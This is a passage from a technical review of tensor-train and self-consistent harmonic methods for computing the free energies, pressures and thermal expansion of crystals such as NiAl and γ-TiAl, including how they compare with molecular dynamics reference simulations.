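| All three | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | None |
| Only the joining spring | 0.0033 | 0.0050 | 50% too high |
| Only the two site springs | 0.0067 | 0.0050 | 25% too low |

If all the springs soften at the same rate, the ratio of det H to the product of its diagonal entries stays the same, and the pressure is exact even if the error in the free energy is large. This is probably why rank one worked for copper, whose nearest-neighbour bonds are all of one kind and provide most of its stiffness. Forces between more distant atoms change at a different rate, so a small error in the pressure should remain.

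The copper test may not have been able to detect a 5% error in the thermal part of the pressure. Atomic motion contributes roughly 2 GPa to copper's pressure at 300 K, so the error would be 0.1 GPa, which is hard to see on a graph of three densities whose pressures differ by about 10 GPa.

### What has to cancel in tin

An error in tin's free energy cancels only if it is the same for both structures. Agreement to within 25 K requires the difference between the two Gibbs energies to be accurate to about 0.5 to 2 meV per atom, or 0.013 to 0.05 kT at 460 K. The simplest close-packed crystal in the table above has an error of 0.25 kT, so if tin's errors are at least that large, 80% to 95% of the error must cancel between the structures.

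The formula does not guarantee this. The open structure of α-tin combines stiff bonds with soft shearing motions, and β-tin has a different symmetry. If α-tin had the same error as the made-up crystal in the last row, and β-tin had the same error as the copper structure, α-tin's calculated free energy would be 15 meV per atom too high relative to β-tin's at 460 K. The predicted transition temperature would then be at least 160 K too low.

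Truong and colleagues found close agreement with Calphy, so the errors for the two tin structures can't differ much unless something else offsets the difference. β-tin also has soft modes, and the two errors may be similar for this potential. But that similarity would be specific to tin and this potential, and one could not assume it for another pair of structures.

This would be easy to check by computing the Hessian of each structure from the same MEAM potential and comparing the Hessian's determinant with the product of its diagonal entries. The comparison would give the rank-one error for each structure in the harmonic approximation, without long simulations. Truong and colleagues do not report such a check.

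### The test on two alloys

In November 2026, Alexandrov and Petsev, two of the original authors, reported a stricter test. They applied rank-one direct TT-cross to two ordered alloys, NiAl and γ-TiAl (titanium–aluminium), between 100 and 800 K, and compared the results with molecular dynamics.

| | NiAl | γ-TiAl |
|---|---|---|
| Energy error | Within 1 meV per atom | Within 3 meV per atom |
| Pressure error, atoms scanned along x, y and z | −6 to −7% | +1 to +2%, axes not specified |
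| Pressure error, scanned along the normal modes | +14 to +16% | |

The energies agree well, as equipartition predicts. The pressures are a better test of the approximation than they were for argon, because the researchers fixed each alloy at the volume where the motionless lattice has no pressure. All of the pressure then comes from the motion of the atoms, so a 6% error in the total pressure is also a 6% error in the thermal part.

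The harmonic calculation shows how errors in the pressure can arise. At 100 K, the coupling between nickel and aluminium atoms contributes 0.095 GPa, or about 14% of the simulated pressure. A calculation that treated the two elements separately would give the exact harmonic energy but miss this entire contribution. The rank-one result along x, y and z is off by only half as much, so other omissions must partly offset this one.

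Scanning along the normal modes makes the harmonic part exact, even at rank one, but for NiAl it made the pressure less accurate. The remaining error comes from anharmonic coupling, in which a large vibration in one mode changes the stiffness of the others. Scans that excite one mode at a time leave this out. For 54 atoms at 300 K, they gave a ln Z that was too high by 0.76 for the whole cell, which makes the free energy too low by only 0.4 meV per atom. However, the pressure, which depends on the slope of the free energy with volume, was 11.5% too high.

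### Does a higher rank fix it?

A tensor train can in principle include the missing coupling if its rank is high enough. Alexandrov and Petsev tested this on the 54-atom NiAl cell. They wrote the integral as an exactly known harmonic integral multiplied by a correction, and built a tensor train for the correction. Unlike the 2025 method, their program chose the pivots adaptively, starting from three random sets at each rank. It gave these averages along the normal modes:

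| TT rank | Error in ln Z | Error in pressure | Largest condition number | Core-seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.764 | +11.5% | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | +0.125 | +2.9% | 1,600 | 182 |
| 3 | +0.074 | +2.8% | 3,700 | 443 |
| 4 | +0.045 | +2.2% | 26,000 | 935 |
| 6 | +0.007 | +2.0% | 510,000 | 2,124 |

Rank two removes most of the error. Higher ranks barely improve the pressure, although ln Z continues to get closer to the reference. The condition number of a pivot matrix, which measures how much its inverse can magnify small errors, is about half a million by rank six.

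The pressure is hard to calculate accurately because it comes from a small difference between two values of ln Z, which the researchers computed at volumes 0.4% above and below the original. At the simulated pressure, the two values differ by about 2.3, so an error of 0.05 in the difference changes the pressure by 2%.

These runs used the same pivots at all three volumes. Alexandrov and Petsev suspected that this caused the remaining 2% bias, so they repeated the rank-four calculation with new pivots at each volume and five random starts. The pressures from different starts scattered by 4 to 15%, and the sign of the average error varied with the coordinates and the volume step. With five starts they couldn't tell whether reusing the pivots had caused the bias. Reusing pivots does let some errors cancel between volumes, as it also does in the 2025 method, which keeps its pivots fixed.

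The same tests also compared the tensor trains with the exact integrand at 200 random points. The typical difference was 82 to 100% of the integrand's size. So a train can give a nearly correct integral even if it approximates the function poorly at most of the points that matter, and an accurate ln Z doesn't prove that the crystal's Boltzmann factor has a low rank.

They attribute the high rank to the number of couplings. In normal-mode coordinates, the anharmonic energy couples each of the d modes to every other, through about d² weak terms. For 54 atoms, d is 159, which gives roughly 25,000 terms. The Boltzmann factor is the exponential of their sum, and the rank required to represent it grows with the number of terms.

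Raising the rank also uses up the time the method was supposed to save. A rank-six run took 2,124 core-seconds, whereas a 120-picosecond molecular dynamics run of the same cell at 800 K took six seconds on a workstation.

Fixing the pivots at typical thermal displacements did not solve the problem either. Ranks two to eight gave pressures between −3.9 and 7.6 GPa, compared with 1.96 GPa from the simulation. The 2025 paper uses superdiagonal pivots instead, so this result does not directly test its rank-two formula.

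### Why two results for the same axes disagree

For NiAl, scans along x, y and z gave a pressure that was 6 to 7% too low. In the rank study, however, the same axes gave a rank-one pressure about 44 times too high, and at higher ranks the program could not produce a usable pressure. Alexandrov and Petsev do not explain the disagreement, which probably comes from the choice of pivots.

They label the first result "independent-atom", which suggests that the pivot was the perfect lattice, as in the 2025 method. In the rank study, the search started from random pivots. Such a search moves one or two coordinates at a time, so it can get stuck at an arrangement in which many atoms have shifted together.

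For the two coupled atoms, an off-centre pivot changes the rank-one estimate of Z. The estimate falls to 0.72 of its centred value if the pivot moves both atoms by one typical thermal displacement in the same direction, and rises to 2.7 times that value if it moves them in opposite directions. With 54 atoms, many such factors multiply. These factors also change with the stiffness of the springs, and therefore with volume, which produces a false pressure.

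The size of the error supports this explanation. In the rank study, the rank-one ln Z along x, y and z was too low by 89 for the 54 atoms, or 1.6 per atom, which is far larger than any error from missing coupling in the first table. If the explanation is right, placing the pivot by hand at the perfect lattice is essential in these coordinates, as Truong and colleagues argued.

### The case from symmetry

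Truong and colleagues argue that a low rank suits simple crystals because their symmetry places the tensor's largest entries along the superdiagonal. They say that if the peak is steep, one or two pivots there nearly satisfy the maximum-volume rule. Alexandrov and Petsev made a stronger claim in 2026, that the Boltzmann factor of crystals of identical atoms, such as copper, argon and tin, "has rank one or two".

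Crystal symmetry reduces the number of scans, but it doesn't weaken the coupling between atoms, so it can't by itself make the rank-one approximation accurate. The spring model with copper's structure has the same symmetry as copper, and its rank-one free energy is still off by 0.25 kT per atom. A steeper peak doesn't reduce the error either, because the error of a harmonic crystal in units of kT is the same at every temperature.

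The argument is stronger when limited to particular properties. In a crystal with one dominant kind of bond, the missing coupling changes Z by nearly the same factor at every volume, so it has little effect on the pressure. It has no effect on the energy of a harmonic crystal. But an ordered alloy has several kinds of bond, which may soften at different rates. Alexandrov and Petsev similarly attribute the failure in alloys to the two elements vibrating differently.

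### Other assumptions

The method assumes that the atoms stay near a single arrangement, which rules out liquids, as well as crystals whose atoms often hop between sites. Crystals that switch between several distorted forms are also a problem. Scans that start from one energy minimum can include a second if moving one atom along an axis leads to it, but they will miss it if many atoms have to move together.

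A single scan is enough only when all the sites are equivalent, as they are in a perfect crystal of identical atoms. A missing atom or a surface breaks this equivalence, and the formula then needs a separate scan for each inequivalent atom. In a disordered alloy, one would also have to sum over the ways of distributing the elements among the sites, because that sum contributes to the free energy.

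**Classical nuclei.** At 300 K, the leading quantum correction for copper raises the free energy by about 2 meV per atom and the energy by about 4 meV, if each coordinate has a stiffness of 6 eV/Å². The energy correction is larger than the 1 meV energy error for NiAl. Near room temperature the correction would be easy to add, because it depends only on the curvature of the one-atom scan and the atom's mass. At low temperatures it requires the whole vibrational spectrum, which the scans along x, y and z don't provide.

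The method takes the potential as given. Truong and colleagues write in their conclusions that it evaluates the integrals "from first principles", a phrase that in materials science usually means calculating the energy from quantum mechanics without fitting it to data. The potentials in the paper are fitted formulas and a trained neural network, so the phrase fits only in the sense that the method starts from Gibbs's integral instead of a simulation.

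The method gains speed without any loss of accuracy that the published copper test could detect. For NiAl, the rank-one approximation gives pressure errors of 6 to 16%. The error in the absolute free energy of copper is probably several meV per atom, but Truong and colleagues did not compare that quantity with a reference.

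## How was the method extended to alloys?

Direct TT-cross remained unreliable for the nickel–aluminium alloy NiAl even at higher rank, so Alexandrov and Petsev, both at the University of New Mexico, used tensor trains differently. Their November 2026 method, TT-SCHA, describes most of the crystal's thermal motion with a set of coupled springs and uses tensor trains to help compute averages over that motion. The spring model comes from the self-consistent harmonic approximation (SCHA), which dates from the 1950s.

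### Springs that match the average curvature

The ordinary harmonic approximation measures stiffness at the lattice sites. A vibrating atom is usually somewhere else, where the potential energy may curve more or less steeply. SCHA therefore averages the curvature over the vibration. The size of the vibration depends in turn on the stiffness, so the same quantity appears on both sides of the equation:

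Φ = ⟨∇²U⟩_Φ

Here Φ is the matrix of spring constants, including those between atoms. ∇²U is the matrix of second derivatives of the true potential energy at a displaced arrangement of the atoms, and the brackets denote its average over the thermal motion of a crystal with springs Φ. Errea, Calandra and Mauri (2013) write in *Anharmonic free energies and phonon dispersions from the stochastic self-consistent harmonic approximation* that Hooton proposed the approximation and that Choquard and Werthamer developed it further.

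These springs are also the ones that give the best estimate of the free energy. Let U_Φ be the energy of the springs (plus the energy U₀ of the motionless lattice), Z_Φ their configurational integral, and W = U − U_Φ the part of the energy that they miss. Then it is exactly true that

Z = Z_Φ ⟨exp(−βW)⟩_Φ

The average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Taking logarithms gives the Gibbs–Bogoliubov inequality:

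F ≤ F_GB = F_Φ + ⟨W⟩_Φ

Any choice of springs gives an F_GB at or above the true free energy, so the best springs are those that minimize F_GB. Kirkwood used a similar search in 1950 for the cell model, but only among products with one factor per molecule. SCHA searches among coupled springs, so it includes the coupling that the cell model and the rank-one formula omit.

With a single coordinate, one can see why the lowest F_GB belongs to the averaged curvature. A spring of stiffness φ spreads the atom's position over a bell curve with variance σ² = kT/φ, and

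F_GB = ⟨U⟩ − ½ kT ln(2πeσ²)

As σ² grows, the first term rises at a rate of ½⟨U″⟩ and the second falls at a rate of kT/(2σ²). The rates are equal when ⟨U″⟩ = kT/σ² = φ.

For example, the well U = kT(x²/2 + x⁴/16) gets steeper further out. Its curvature, in units of kT, is 1 at the centre and 1 + 0.75/φ on average. Starting from φ = 1 and repeatedly inserting the latest value into this average gives 1.75, 1.43, 1.53, 1.49 and so on, settling at 1.5. The resulting free energy is 0.007 kT above the exact value, whereas the ordinary harmonic result is 0.113 kT below it.

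For a crystal, the calculation starts from the ordinary harmonic springs and proceeds in the same way. In NiAl, the remaining error shrinks by a factor of about 11 at each step. At 800 K and the volume of the motionless lattice, the final average stiffness is 3.6% above its value at the lattice sites, and the four softest modes become 45% stiffer.

The hard part is computing the average over hundreds of coordinates at once. *A Perspective on Conventional High-Temperature Superconductors at High Pressure*, a 2019 review, explains that SCHA once required expensive high-order derivatives of the energy at every step. The stochastic version introduced by Errea and colleagues averages over randomly chosen arrangements instead. It also treats the nuclei quantum mechanically. *The Stochastic Self-Consistent Harmonic Approximation* (Monacelli and colleagues, 2021) reviews its use for superconducting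 hydrides and thermoelectric materials. But random sampling leaves noise. For 54 atoms of NiAl, the stiffness matrix was still uncertain by about 1.5% after 40,000 samples. TT-SCHA computes the same averages without random samples, though only for classical nuclei.

### Correcting for what the springs miss

A bond is usually easier to stretch than to compress, and no spring can represent this. Alexandrov and Petsev therefore add corrections from an expansion of the exact formula for Z:

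F = F_GB − (β/2)κ₂ + (β²/6)κ₃ − (β³/24)κ₄ + …

κ₂ is the variance of W over the motion of the springs. κ₃ and κ₄ are its third and fourth cumulants, which measure how far the distribution of W departs from a bell curve.

The largest correction comes from the third derivatives of the energy. Physicists call it the bubble, after the shape of its diagram:

F_b = −(kT/12) Σ X²

Each X couples three vibration modes. It is the thermal average of a third derivative of U, multiplied by the typical thermal displacements of the three modes and divided by kT. X² is roughly proportional to temperature, so F_b grows roughly as T².

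The next three terms, built from averaged third and fourth derivatives, grow as T³ and partly cancel. For 108 atoms of the titanium–aluminium alloy γ-TiAl at 800 K, they are −24, +63 and −59 meV, which add up to −20 meV, so leaving out any one of them would cause a larger error than leaving out all three.

For 128 atoms of NiAl at 800 K, simulations put the true free energy 2.32 ± 0.01 meV per atom below F_GB. The bubble accounts for 2.09 meV of this difference and the T³ terms for 0.20 meV.

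The corrected free energy is no longer an upper bound. In the one-coordinate example, the well is symmetric, so the bubble is zero. The first T³ term then lowers the free energy by 0.009 kT. Only 0.007 kT was needed to reach the exact value, so the result is slightly too low.

In *First-order correction to the self-consistent harmonic approximation free energy*, Yue, Alkorta and colleagues (2026) derived the bubble correction separately and applied it to scandium trifluoride, a crystal that shrinks when heated over a wide range of temperatures. The correction only modestly changed the temperature at which the crystal starts to expand instead, but it appreciably shifted the pressure at which the cubic structure becomes unstable. So a small term in the free energy can matter more for quantities that depend on the free energy's slope. Yue and colleagues also tried replacing the averaged third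 derivatives, which TT-SCHA uses, with ones taken at the lattice sites. This seemed to improve the calculated thermal expansion but made some vibrations softer than measured.

### What the tensor train does now

Direct TT-cross has to represent the exponential of the whole crystal's energy, so thousands of weak couplings multiply together and raise the rank. TT-SCHA needs only averages of the energy and its derivatives. Because the energy is a sum, each term can be averaged separately.

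How many coordinates a term involves depends on the potential. Alexandrov and Petsev use embedded-atom potentials, in which

U = ½ Σ φ_ij(r_ij) + Σ F_i(ρ_i)

The first sum runs over pairs of atoms. In the second, ρ_i is the electron density that the neighbours of atom i produce at its position, and F_i is the energy of placing the atom in that density.

A pair term depends only on three numbers, the components of one atom's displacement relative to the other. For a crystal of springs, these numbers also follow a bell curve, so averaging a pair term takes one three-dimensional integral. A grid with 24 points along each axis has 13,824 points, so this integral needs no tensor train.

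The embedding term is harder because ρ_i depends on many atoms, 88 of them in NiAl. Alexandrov and Petsev split F_i into its tangent at the average density and a remainder that comes from the curvature of F_i. The tangent is linear in ρ_i, and ρ_i is a sum over neighbours, so the tangent part also separates into pair terms, and only the remainder goes into a tensor train.

The remainder has a low rank because it depends on the coordinates only through a single sum. The sum itself has rank two, with a running total passed along the chain. Its square has rank three, because each link must also carry the square of the running total. A polynomial of degree p in the sum has rank at most p + 1, however many coordinates there are.

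Alexandrov and Petsev choose coordinates in which a sum of one-coordinate functions accounts for about 98% of the variance of the electron density in NiAl. They limit the tensor train's rank to 6, or 10 for the quantity that gives the pressure. The full tensor for one atom in a 128-atom crystal would have about 10²⁶⁹ entries, while the train stores about 70,000 numbers.

They also change how the program chooses pivots. The remainder is largest at the edges of the grid, where the atoms almost never go, so ordinary cross interpolation would put its pivots there. They therefore multiply each entry by the square root of its weight in the average, which moves the pivots to the likely arrangements, and divide this factor out afterwards. In one test, where the true average was 0.09 meV, the unweighted method gave 0.68 meV and the weighted method gave 0.088 meV at rank three.

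The tensor train computes only a small remainder, which for NiAl at 300 K contributes 0.5% of the stiffness matrix and 0.7% of the pressure. The remainder still can't be ignored, because dropping it between 600 and 1000 K changes the free energy of either alloy by roughly 0.4 to 0.7 meV per atom and the pressure of NiAl by 66 to 120 MPa. But most of TT-SCHA's accuracy comes from the coupled springs, the pair integrals and the corrections.

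### Why the cost stops growing with the crystal

All nickel atoms in a perfect NiAl crystal have the same surroundings, and so do all aluminium atoms. The program therefore needs embedding averages for only two atoms and pair averages for 336 pairs, whatever the size of the crystal.

The first version of the code did not take full advantage of this. It stored the springs between every pair of atoms, and its running time eventually grew as the square of the number of atoms. Alexandrov and Petsev rewrote it to store only the springs between one atom of each element and its neighbours within five lattice spacings. Only one step now depends on the number of atoms, a Fourier transform that turns the spring constants into the correlations between displacements. The times below are for fitting the springs of NiAl at 800 K and one volume, without the corrections.

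| Atoms | First code | Rewritten code | MD, 120 picoseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 44 s | 28 s | 6 s |
| 250 | 103 s | 69 s | 26 s |
| 1,024 | 1,183 s | 70 s | 128 s |
| 65,536 | | 72 s | |
| 524,288 | | 81 s | |

For the infinite crystal, the bubble and most of the T³ terms become integrals over the wavelengths and directions of the vibrations, so the amount of computation they require doesn't depend on the number of atoms either.

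This advantage comes from the repeating lattice rather than from tensor trains, so the ordinary harmonic formula and the single-fibre formula of the 2025 method have it too. The advantage would largely disappear for a crystal with defects, where many atoms have different surroundings.

### The test against 65,536 atoms

For the main test, Alexandrov and Petsev simulated 65,536 atoms of each alloy at a fixed volume, chosen to give a pressure close to zero at 600 K. They calculated the free energy at 600 K with the Frenkel–Ladd method, then extended it to 1000 K using the average energies from simulations at higher temperatures. The table shows the largest differences over five temperatures, with TT-SCHA averaged over three runs.

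| | NiAl | γ-TiAl |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy, per atom | 0.13 meV | 0.13 meV |
| Entropy, per atom | 0.0012 k | 0.0021 k |
| Energy, per atom | 0.23 meV | 0.14 meV |
| Pressure | 20 MPa | 6 MPa |
| Core-seconds, simulation | 463,000 | 411,000 |
| Core-seconds, one TT-SCHA run | 1,110 | 830 |
| Ratio, one run | 420 | 500 |
| Ratio, three runs | 140 | 165 |

The errors in free energy, entropy and energy all stayed within limits the researchers had set beforehand, although NiAl's free energy error came close to its limit of 0.15 meV. At 1000 K, the 20 MPa error in NiAl's pressure is 0.8% of the pressure. Rank-one direct TT-cross had given errors of 6 to 16% in NiAl's pressure in the earlier tests.

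The remaining difference in free energy is systematic. TT-SCHA's value is 0.11 to 0.13 meV per atom below the simulated one at every temperature for both alloys, while the statistical error of the Frenkel–Ladd calculation is only 0.004 meV. At 600 K, the offset is about as large as the contribution of the T³ terms, and without them the two methods would agree to about 0.01 meV. But the difference would then grow to about 0.35 meV by 1000 K, so including the terms does make the predicted change with temperature more accurate. It is unclear why a nearly constant offset remains when they are included. In the earlier made-up example of two crystal structures, an error of 0.13 meV in only one of them would shift the transition temperature by about 5 K.

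The pressure error for NiAl grows with temperature, possibly because the next terms in the expansion matter. Including a rough estimate of those terms reduces the error to between 2 and 8 MPa, but Alexandrov and Petsev have not calculated them and say the cause is not established.

The computing-time ratios are correct for this reference simulation, but it is larger than most calculations need. For iron, Menon and colleagues needed only 3,000 atoms. If that is also enough for these alloys, and simulation time is proportional to the number of atoms, the ratio would fall to about 20 for one TT-SCHA run and about 7 for three. The simulation's statistical error would rise to about 0.02 meV per atom, still well below the difference between the two methods.

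In the researchers' own smaller tests, on 128 atoms of NiAl at 800 K, a chain of simulations accurate to about 0.02 meV per atom took roughly half a core-hour. The first TT-SCHA code took about 0.3 core-hours, which they say is not a speed advantage. The rewritten code averages about 220 core-seconds per temperature, an eighth of the simulations' time. For the pressure alone, TT-SCHA took 1.4 to 3.2 times as long as a 1,024-atom simulation at the temperatures tested. The method saves the most time in computing the free energy of a very large perfect crystal to high precision.

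### Thermal expansion and elastic constants

Repeating the calculation at several volumes shows at which volume the pressure is zero, and so how the crystal expands with temperature. The potential for γ-TiAl comes from *Interatomic potentials for atomistic simulations of the Ti-Al system* (2003) by Zope and Mishin, who also calculated the alloy's thermal expansion. The figures below are increases in length relative to the length at 400 K.

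| Temperature | TT-SCHA | Monte Carlo | Quasi-harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 K | 0.314% | 0.32% | 0.30% |
| 800 K | 0.662% | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| 1000 K | 1.038% | 1.05% | 1.18% |

At 1000 K, TT-SCHA stays close to the Monte Carlo result, while the quasi-harmonic approximation overestimates the expansion. One would expect anharmonic corrections to help at this temperature. All three methods use the same potential, and Zope and Mishin call γ-TiAl "probably a borderline case" for embedded-atom potentials.

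Straining the crystal slightly and recalculating the free energy gives its elastic constants. For γ-TiAl, the resistance to stretching along one axis, C₁₁, falls from 171 GPa at 300 K to 115 GPa at 1000 K. Alexandrov and Petsev reproduced all six published elastic constants of this potential to within 1 GPa, but only for a motionless lattice and without the tensor train. They had no published values to compare with at the higher temperatures. At 1000 K, single runs varied by up to about 5 GPa, so they averaged nine runs.

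### Two errors in the reference simulations

While checking the free energy of the 128-atom NiAl crystal at 800 K, Alexandrov and Petsev found that two of their simulation methods, molecular dynamics with LAMMPS and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, disagreed by 15 meV for the whole crystal, or 0.12 meV per atom. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the atoms random velocities, follows their motion for a while, and then accepts or rejects the result.

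To find the cause, they ran both methods on a crystal of ideal springs, for which the answer is known, and found a fault in each.

The fault in the molecular dynamics was in the thermostat. A Langevin thermostat slows every atom with friction and gives it random kicks, and the two must balance for the temperature to be right. The random kicks do not quite add up to zero, so the whole crystal slowly drifts. The manual page for LAMMPS's *fix langevin command* describes an option that prevents this by subtracting an equal share of the total random force from each atom. But the correct size of a kick depends on the atom's mass, and a nickel atom is more than twice as heavy as an aluminium atom, so subtracting equal shares upsets the balance. The result for the spring crystal was 16.0 ± 2.4 meV too high with this option, and the error fell to 2.1 ± 2.4 meV, which is consistent with zero, without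 it. Giving both elements the same mass also removed the bias.

At first, the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs followed the motion for the same length of time at every step. If a vibration completes a whole number of half-cycles in that time, it returns to its starting position or the mirror image of it, so the simulation barely explores that vibration. This caused an error of −22 ± 6.5 meV on the spring crystal, or +74 ± 5 meV from a different starting point. Choosing the length of time at random fixed the problem.

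On the real NiAl potential, only the thermostat caused a measurable bias. With both faults corrected, the two methods agreed to within 1.8 ± 3.8 meV for the whole crystal, and their common value was 3.3 ± 1.5 meV below TT-SCHA's.

The tensor-train result provided a value without sampling noise to compare against, and the paper credits it with exposing these errors. But the two simulations also disagreed with each other, and tests on the spring crystal revealed the causes. The thermostat error is similar in size to the 0.12 meV offset in the 65,536-atom test, but it probably does not explain that offset. Each atom's share of the total random force shrinks as the crystal grows, so the error per atom should be negligible in a crystal that large.

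### What is proved and what is only checked

The Gibbs–Bogoliubov inequality is a standard theorem. Alexandrov and Petsev also prove that:

- the embedded-atom energy splits exactly into pair terms and a remainder;
- the averages of a given tensor train follow exactly from its cores on the chosen grid;
- atoms that a lattice translation maps onto each other have the same averages.

Another theorem bounds the error of the fitted springs, provided that each fitting step brings any two sets of springs closer together by at least a fixed factor. The researchers have not proved that the fitting meets this condition, but they measured the factor for the pair part. With that value, the error of the final springs is at most about 1.1 times the error of a single step.

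Numerical checks also support treating the remainder as low-rank. Raising the rank limit from 6 to 12 changed the free energy by at most 0.012 meV per atom and the pressure by at most 4.5 MPa.

There is also no proof that the expansion converges. It is an asymptotic series, so adding terms may improve the result at first and later make it worse. As a practical check, the researchers compare the T³ terms with the bubble. The ratio of the two rises from 0.08 to 0.13 for NiAl between 600 and 1000 K, and from 0.06 to 0.09 for γ-TiAl. They make no claim about cases where this ratio isn't small.

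Although the method avoids random sampling, its results vary between runs because the search for pivots starts from a random set. Changing this set typically changes the pressure by 2 to 4 MPa, and at most by about 9 MPa. More sweeps or a higher rank did not reliably reduce this scatter, so the main results average three runs. The integrals for the corrections use evenly spread points with a fixed random shift, which leaves an error of 0.2% in the bubble and 1 to 2% in some of the T³ terms. Both effects change the free energy by far less than its 0.13 meV difference from the simulations.

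### Where the method applies

TT-SCHA expands around one crystal structure at temperatures well below melting. Alexandrov and Petsev exclude phase transitions, melting and defects that strongly rearrange the atoms around them. The two alloys are also perfectly ordered, with each element on its own set of sites, so the method has not been tested on disordered alloys, which include many practical ones.

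TT-SCHA has been shown to work for two embedded-atom potentials, and the argument for a low rank depends on the form of those potentials. That argument does not cover the neural network that Truong and colleagues used for argon, or the potential they used for tin, which depends on the angles between bonds. TT-SCHA therefore cannot yet repeat two of the three tests in the 2025 paper. The stochastic version of SCHA is noisier, but it does not require the potential to have a particular form.

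Alexandrov and Petsev state that they prepared the paper with help from Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. Their Python code and data are available on request.

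## What other new methods compute the same kind of integral?

Direct TT-cross and TT-SCHA both describe a crystal by how far each atom has moved from its lattice site, so neither can treat a liquid. Since 2025, several groups have published methods that compute the same integral or related quantities, mostly using different variables.

### Cells in space instead of numbered atoms

Park and colleagues, at Caltech, number places instead of atoms. They lay a fine grid over a plane and record which grid points hold the centre of a hard disk. The disks have no labels and can go anywhere, so the same description covers a liquid and a crystal. The number of disks varies too, and a chemical potential μ controls how densely they fill the plane. The quantity to compute is then a sum over all numbers of disks:

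Ξ = Σ exp(βμN) Z_N

where Z_N is the configurational integral for N disks, divided by N!.

To keep the network small, they group the grid points into square cells of 6 × 6. Disks cannot overlap, and with the published dimensions, two would fit in one cell only at opposite corners. The method leaves out this rare arrangement, so each cell has 37 states: empty, or a disk at one of the 36 points. A disk could overlap only with disks in the eight surrounding cells, so each cell needs links only to those.

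This gives a two-dimensional network of small tensors. The program sums over all the states by starting at one edge of the network and absorbing one row at a time. It stores the edge as a tensor train and cuts the train's rank back to a set limit after each row.

For an infinite plane, the density converged quickly to the Monte Carlo value when μ was between 0 and 4. At μ = 10 it converged slowly, and at higher values the row-by-row calculation no longer settled quickly. Park and colleagues suspect that the nearby freezing transition causes this. A crystal can sit in many equivalent positions, and their infinite network must represent all of them at once because it has the same tensors everywhere. In a finite box, the walls hold the crystal in place. At μ = 12 the disks crystallised in a box about 19 disk diameters wide, although the walls distorted the usual hexagonal pattern. The calculations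 show both phases but do not locate the transition precisely.

The rank needed for a given accuracy in the free energy did not depend on the size of the box, so the amount of computation grew only linearly with the box's area. The number of Wang–Landau sampling steps grew roughly exponentially. Park and colleagues compared against Wang–Landau because thermodynamic integration depends on the reference system chosen. Their result therefore does not show an advantage over the Frenkel–Ladd method, which does not have this exponential growth.

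They leave three dimensions and longer-range forces to future work, and both will require much more computation. A cube of 6 × 6 × 6 points has 217 states, compared with 37 for a 6 × 6 square. Part of the work in the two-dimensional algorithm grows as the fourth power of the number of states, so that part would be about 1,200 times larger, even before accounting for the more complicated three-dimensional network. The attraction between real atoms also extends beyond neighbouring cells.

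### Adding one interaction at a time

Grimm, Staat and Eaves (2025), in *The Integral Decimation Method for Quantum Dynamics and Statistical Mechanics*, keep the tensor train but build it without cross interpolation. Because the energy is a sum of terms, the Boltzmann factor is a product:

exp(−β(U₁ + U₂ + …)) = exp(−βU₁) exp(−βU₂) …

Integral decimation uses this as follows:

1. Start with a train that equals 1 everywhere, which has rank one.
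2. Multiply it by the factor for one interaction. This raises the rank of the links between the coordinates that interact.
3. Compress the train with a singular value decomposition, dropping every term below a set size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the interactions are in the train.

Unlike cross interpolation, the method does not search for the peak, so it cannot miss it. But it requires an energy that splits into terms with only a few coordinates each, while cross interpolation needs only the values of the energy. A pair potential splits this way, but each term of a neural-network potential usually involves dozens of atoms.

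The cores are sums of polynomials, and temperature can be one of the variables, so the energy and heat capacity come from exact derivatives. Truong and colleagues approximate these derivatives with finite differences.

Grimm and colleagues tested integral decimation on a chiral XY model, a row of 20 arrows that turn in a plane, with the lowest energy when each arrow is at a fixed angle to the next. The free energy, entropy, energy and heat capacity were indistinguishable from those of the transfer-matrix method, which integrates over one arrow after another. This confirms that integral decimation works, but the transfer-matrix method already solves such chains, and a chain in which only neighbours interact is the easiest case for a tensor train.

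Two dimensions are much harder. In *Stochastic Path Compression for Spectral Tensor Networks on Cyclic Graphs* (2026), Grimm and Eaves placed the arrows on a square lattice. A single train through the lattice could handle only 3 × 3 arrows before needing more than a terabyte of memory. This limit does not carry over directly to crystals, because arrows that can turn all the way round are harder to represent than atoms that barely leave their sites. But it fits with Alexandrov and Petsev's results for NiAl, where the Boltzmann factor also seemed to need a high rank.

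Grimm and Eaves therefore gave each arrow its own core, with links along the lattice in both directions. This cut the memory to about a hundredth. But the new network contains closed loops, and no one knows an efficient way to compress such a network optimally. Their program picks closed paths at random, favouring links with the largest ranks, compresses the network along them, and repeats. The large ranks gradually collect in one part of the lattice. For large lattices this saved another 90% of the memory and made calculations possible on 16 × 16 arrows with up to 32 allowed directions each.

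They also computed the free energy of arrows with randomly chosen links. For 16 such arrows, the error was below 1% except at the lowest temperature. The arrows stay in fixed places in all these tests, so the method has not yet been applied to moving atoms.

### Correlations in liquids

*Tensor Networks for Liquids in Heterogeneous Systems* (Johnson, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025) studies a three-dimensional Lennard-Jones liquid, but computes the pair correlation function instead of Z. This function describes how likely a second atom is to be at a given position relative to the first. Together with the density, it determines most thermodynamic properties. It obeys the exact Ornstein–Zernike equation, but that equation contains a second unknown function, so they add the approximate Percus–Yevick equation to solve for both.

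That approximation causes most of the error. For a uniform liquid, the result differed from molecular dynamics by 11.64% in the researchers' overall measure when the tensor train's tolerance was 10⁻², and still by 11.58% when it was 10⁻¹⁰.

For the uniform liquid, each core represents one binary digit of the distance between two atoms, and so one length scale. A tensor train of 316 numbers can replace a grid of 65,536 points. But about 500 ordinary grid points would have been enough for this function, and the tensor train was faster than a plain grid only above roughly 10 million points. It was more useful for a liquid between two parallel plates, where the correlation function depends on three variables and the tensor train was faster than the grid. With the plates only about three atomic diameters apart, the calculated density was close to that from molecular dynamics.

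Johnson and colleagues also measured the rank a tensor train needs to separate different coordinates. A low rank is enough for the x, y and z coordinates of one atom, but the x coordinates of two atoms need a rank almost as high as the number of grid points. The rank is high because the function depends on x₁ − x₂, so its large values lie in a band along a diagonal, as they do for two atoms joined by a spring and not tied to any site. The rank gets closer to its maximum as this band narrows.

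In a crystal, the other neighbours keep both atoms near their sites, so only a short stretch of the diagonal matters. In a liquid the whole diagonal matters, so a tensor train with one core per atomic coordinate would need a high rank even for a single pair of atoms. This makes direct TT-cross a poor candidate for liquids.

### Neural networks that reshape a crystal of springs

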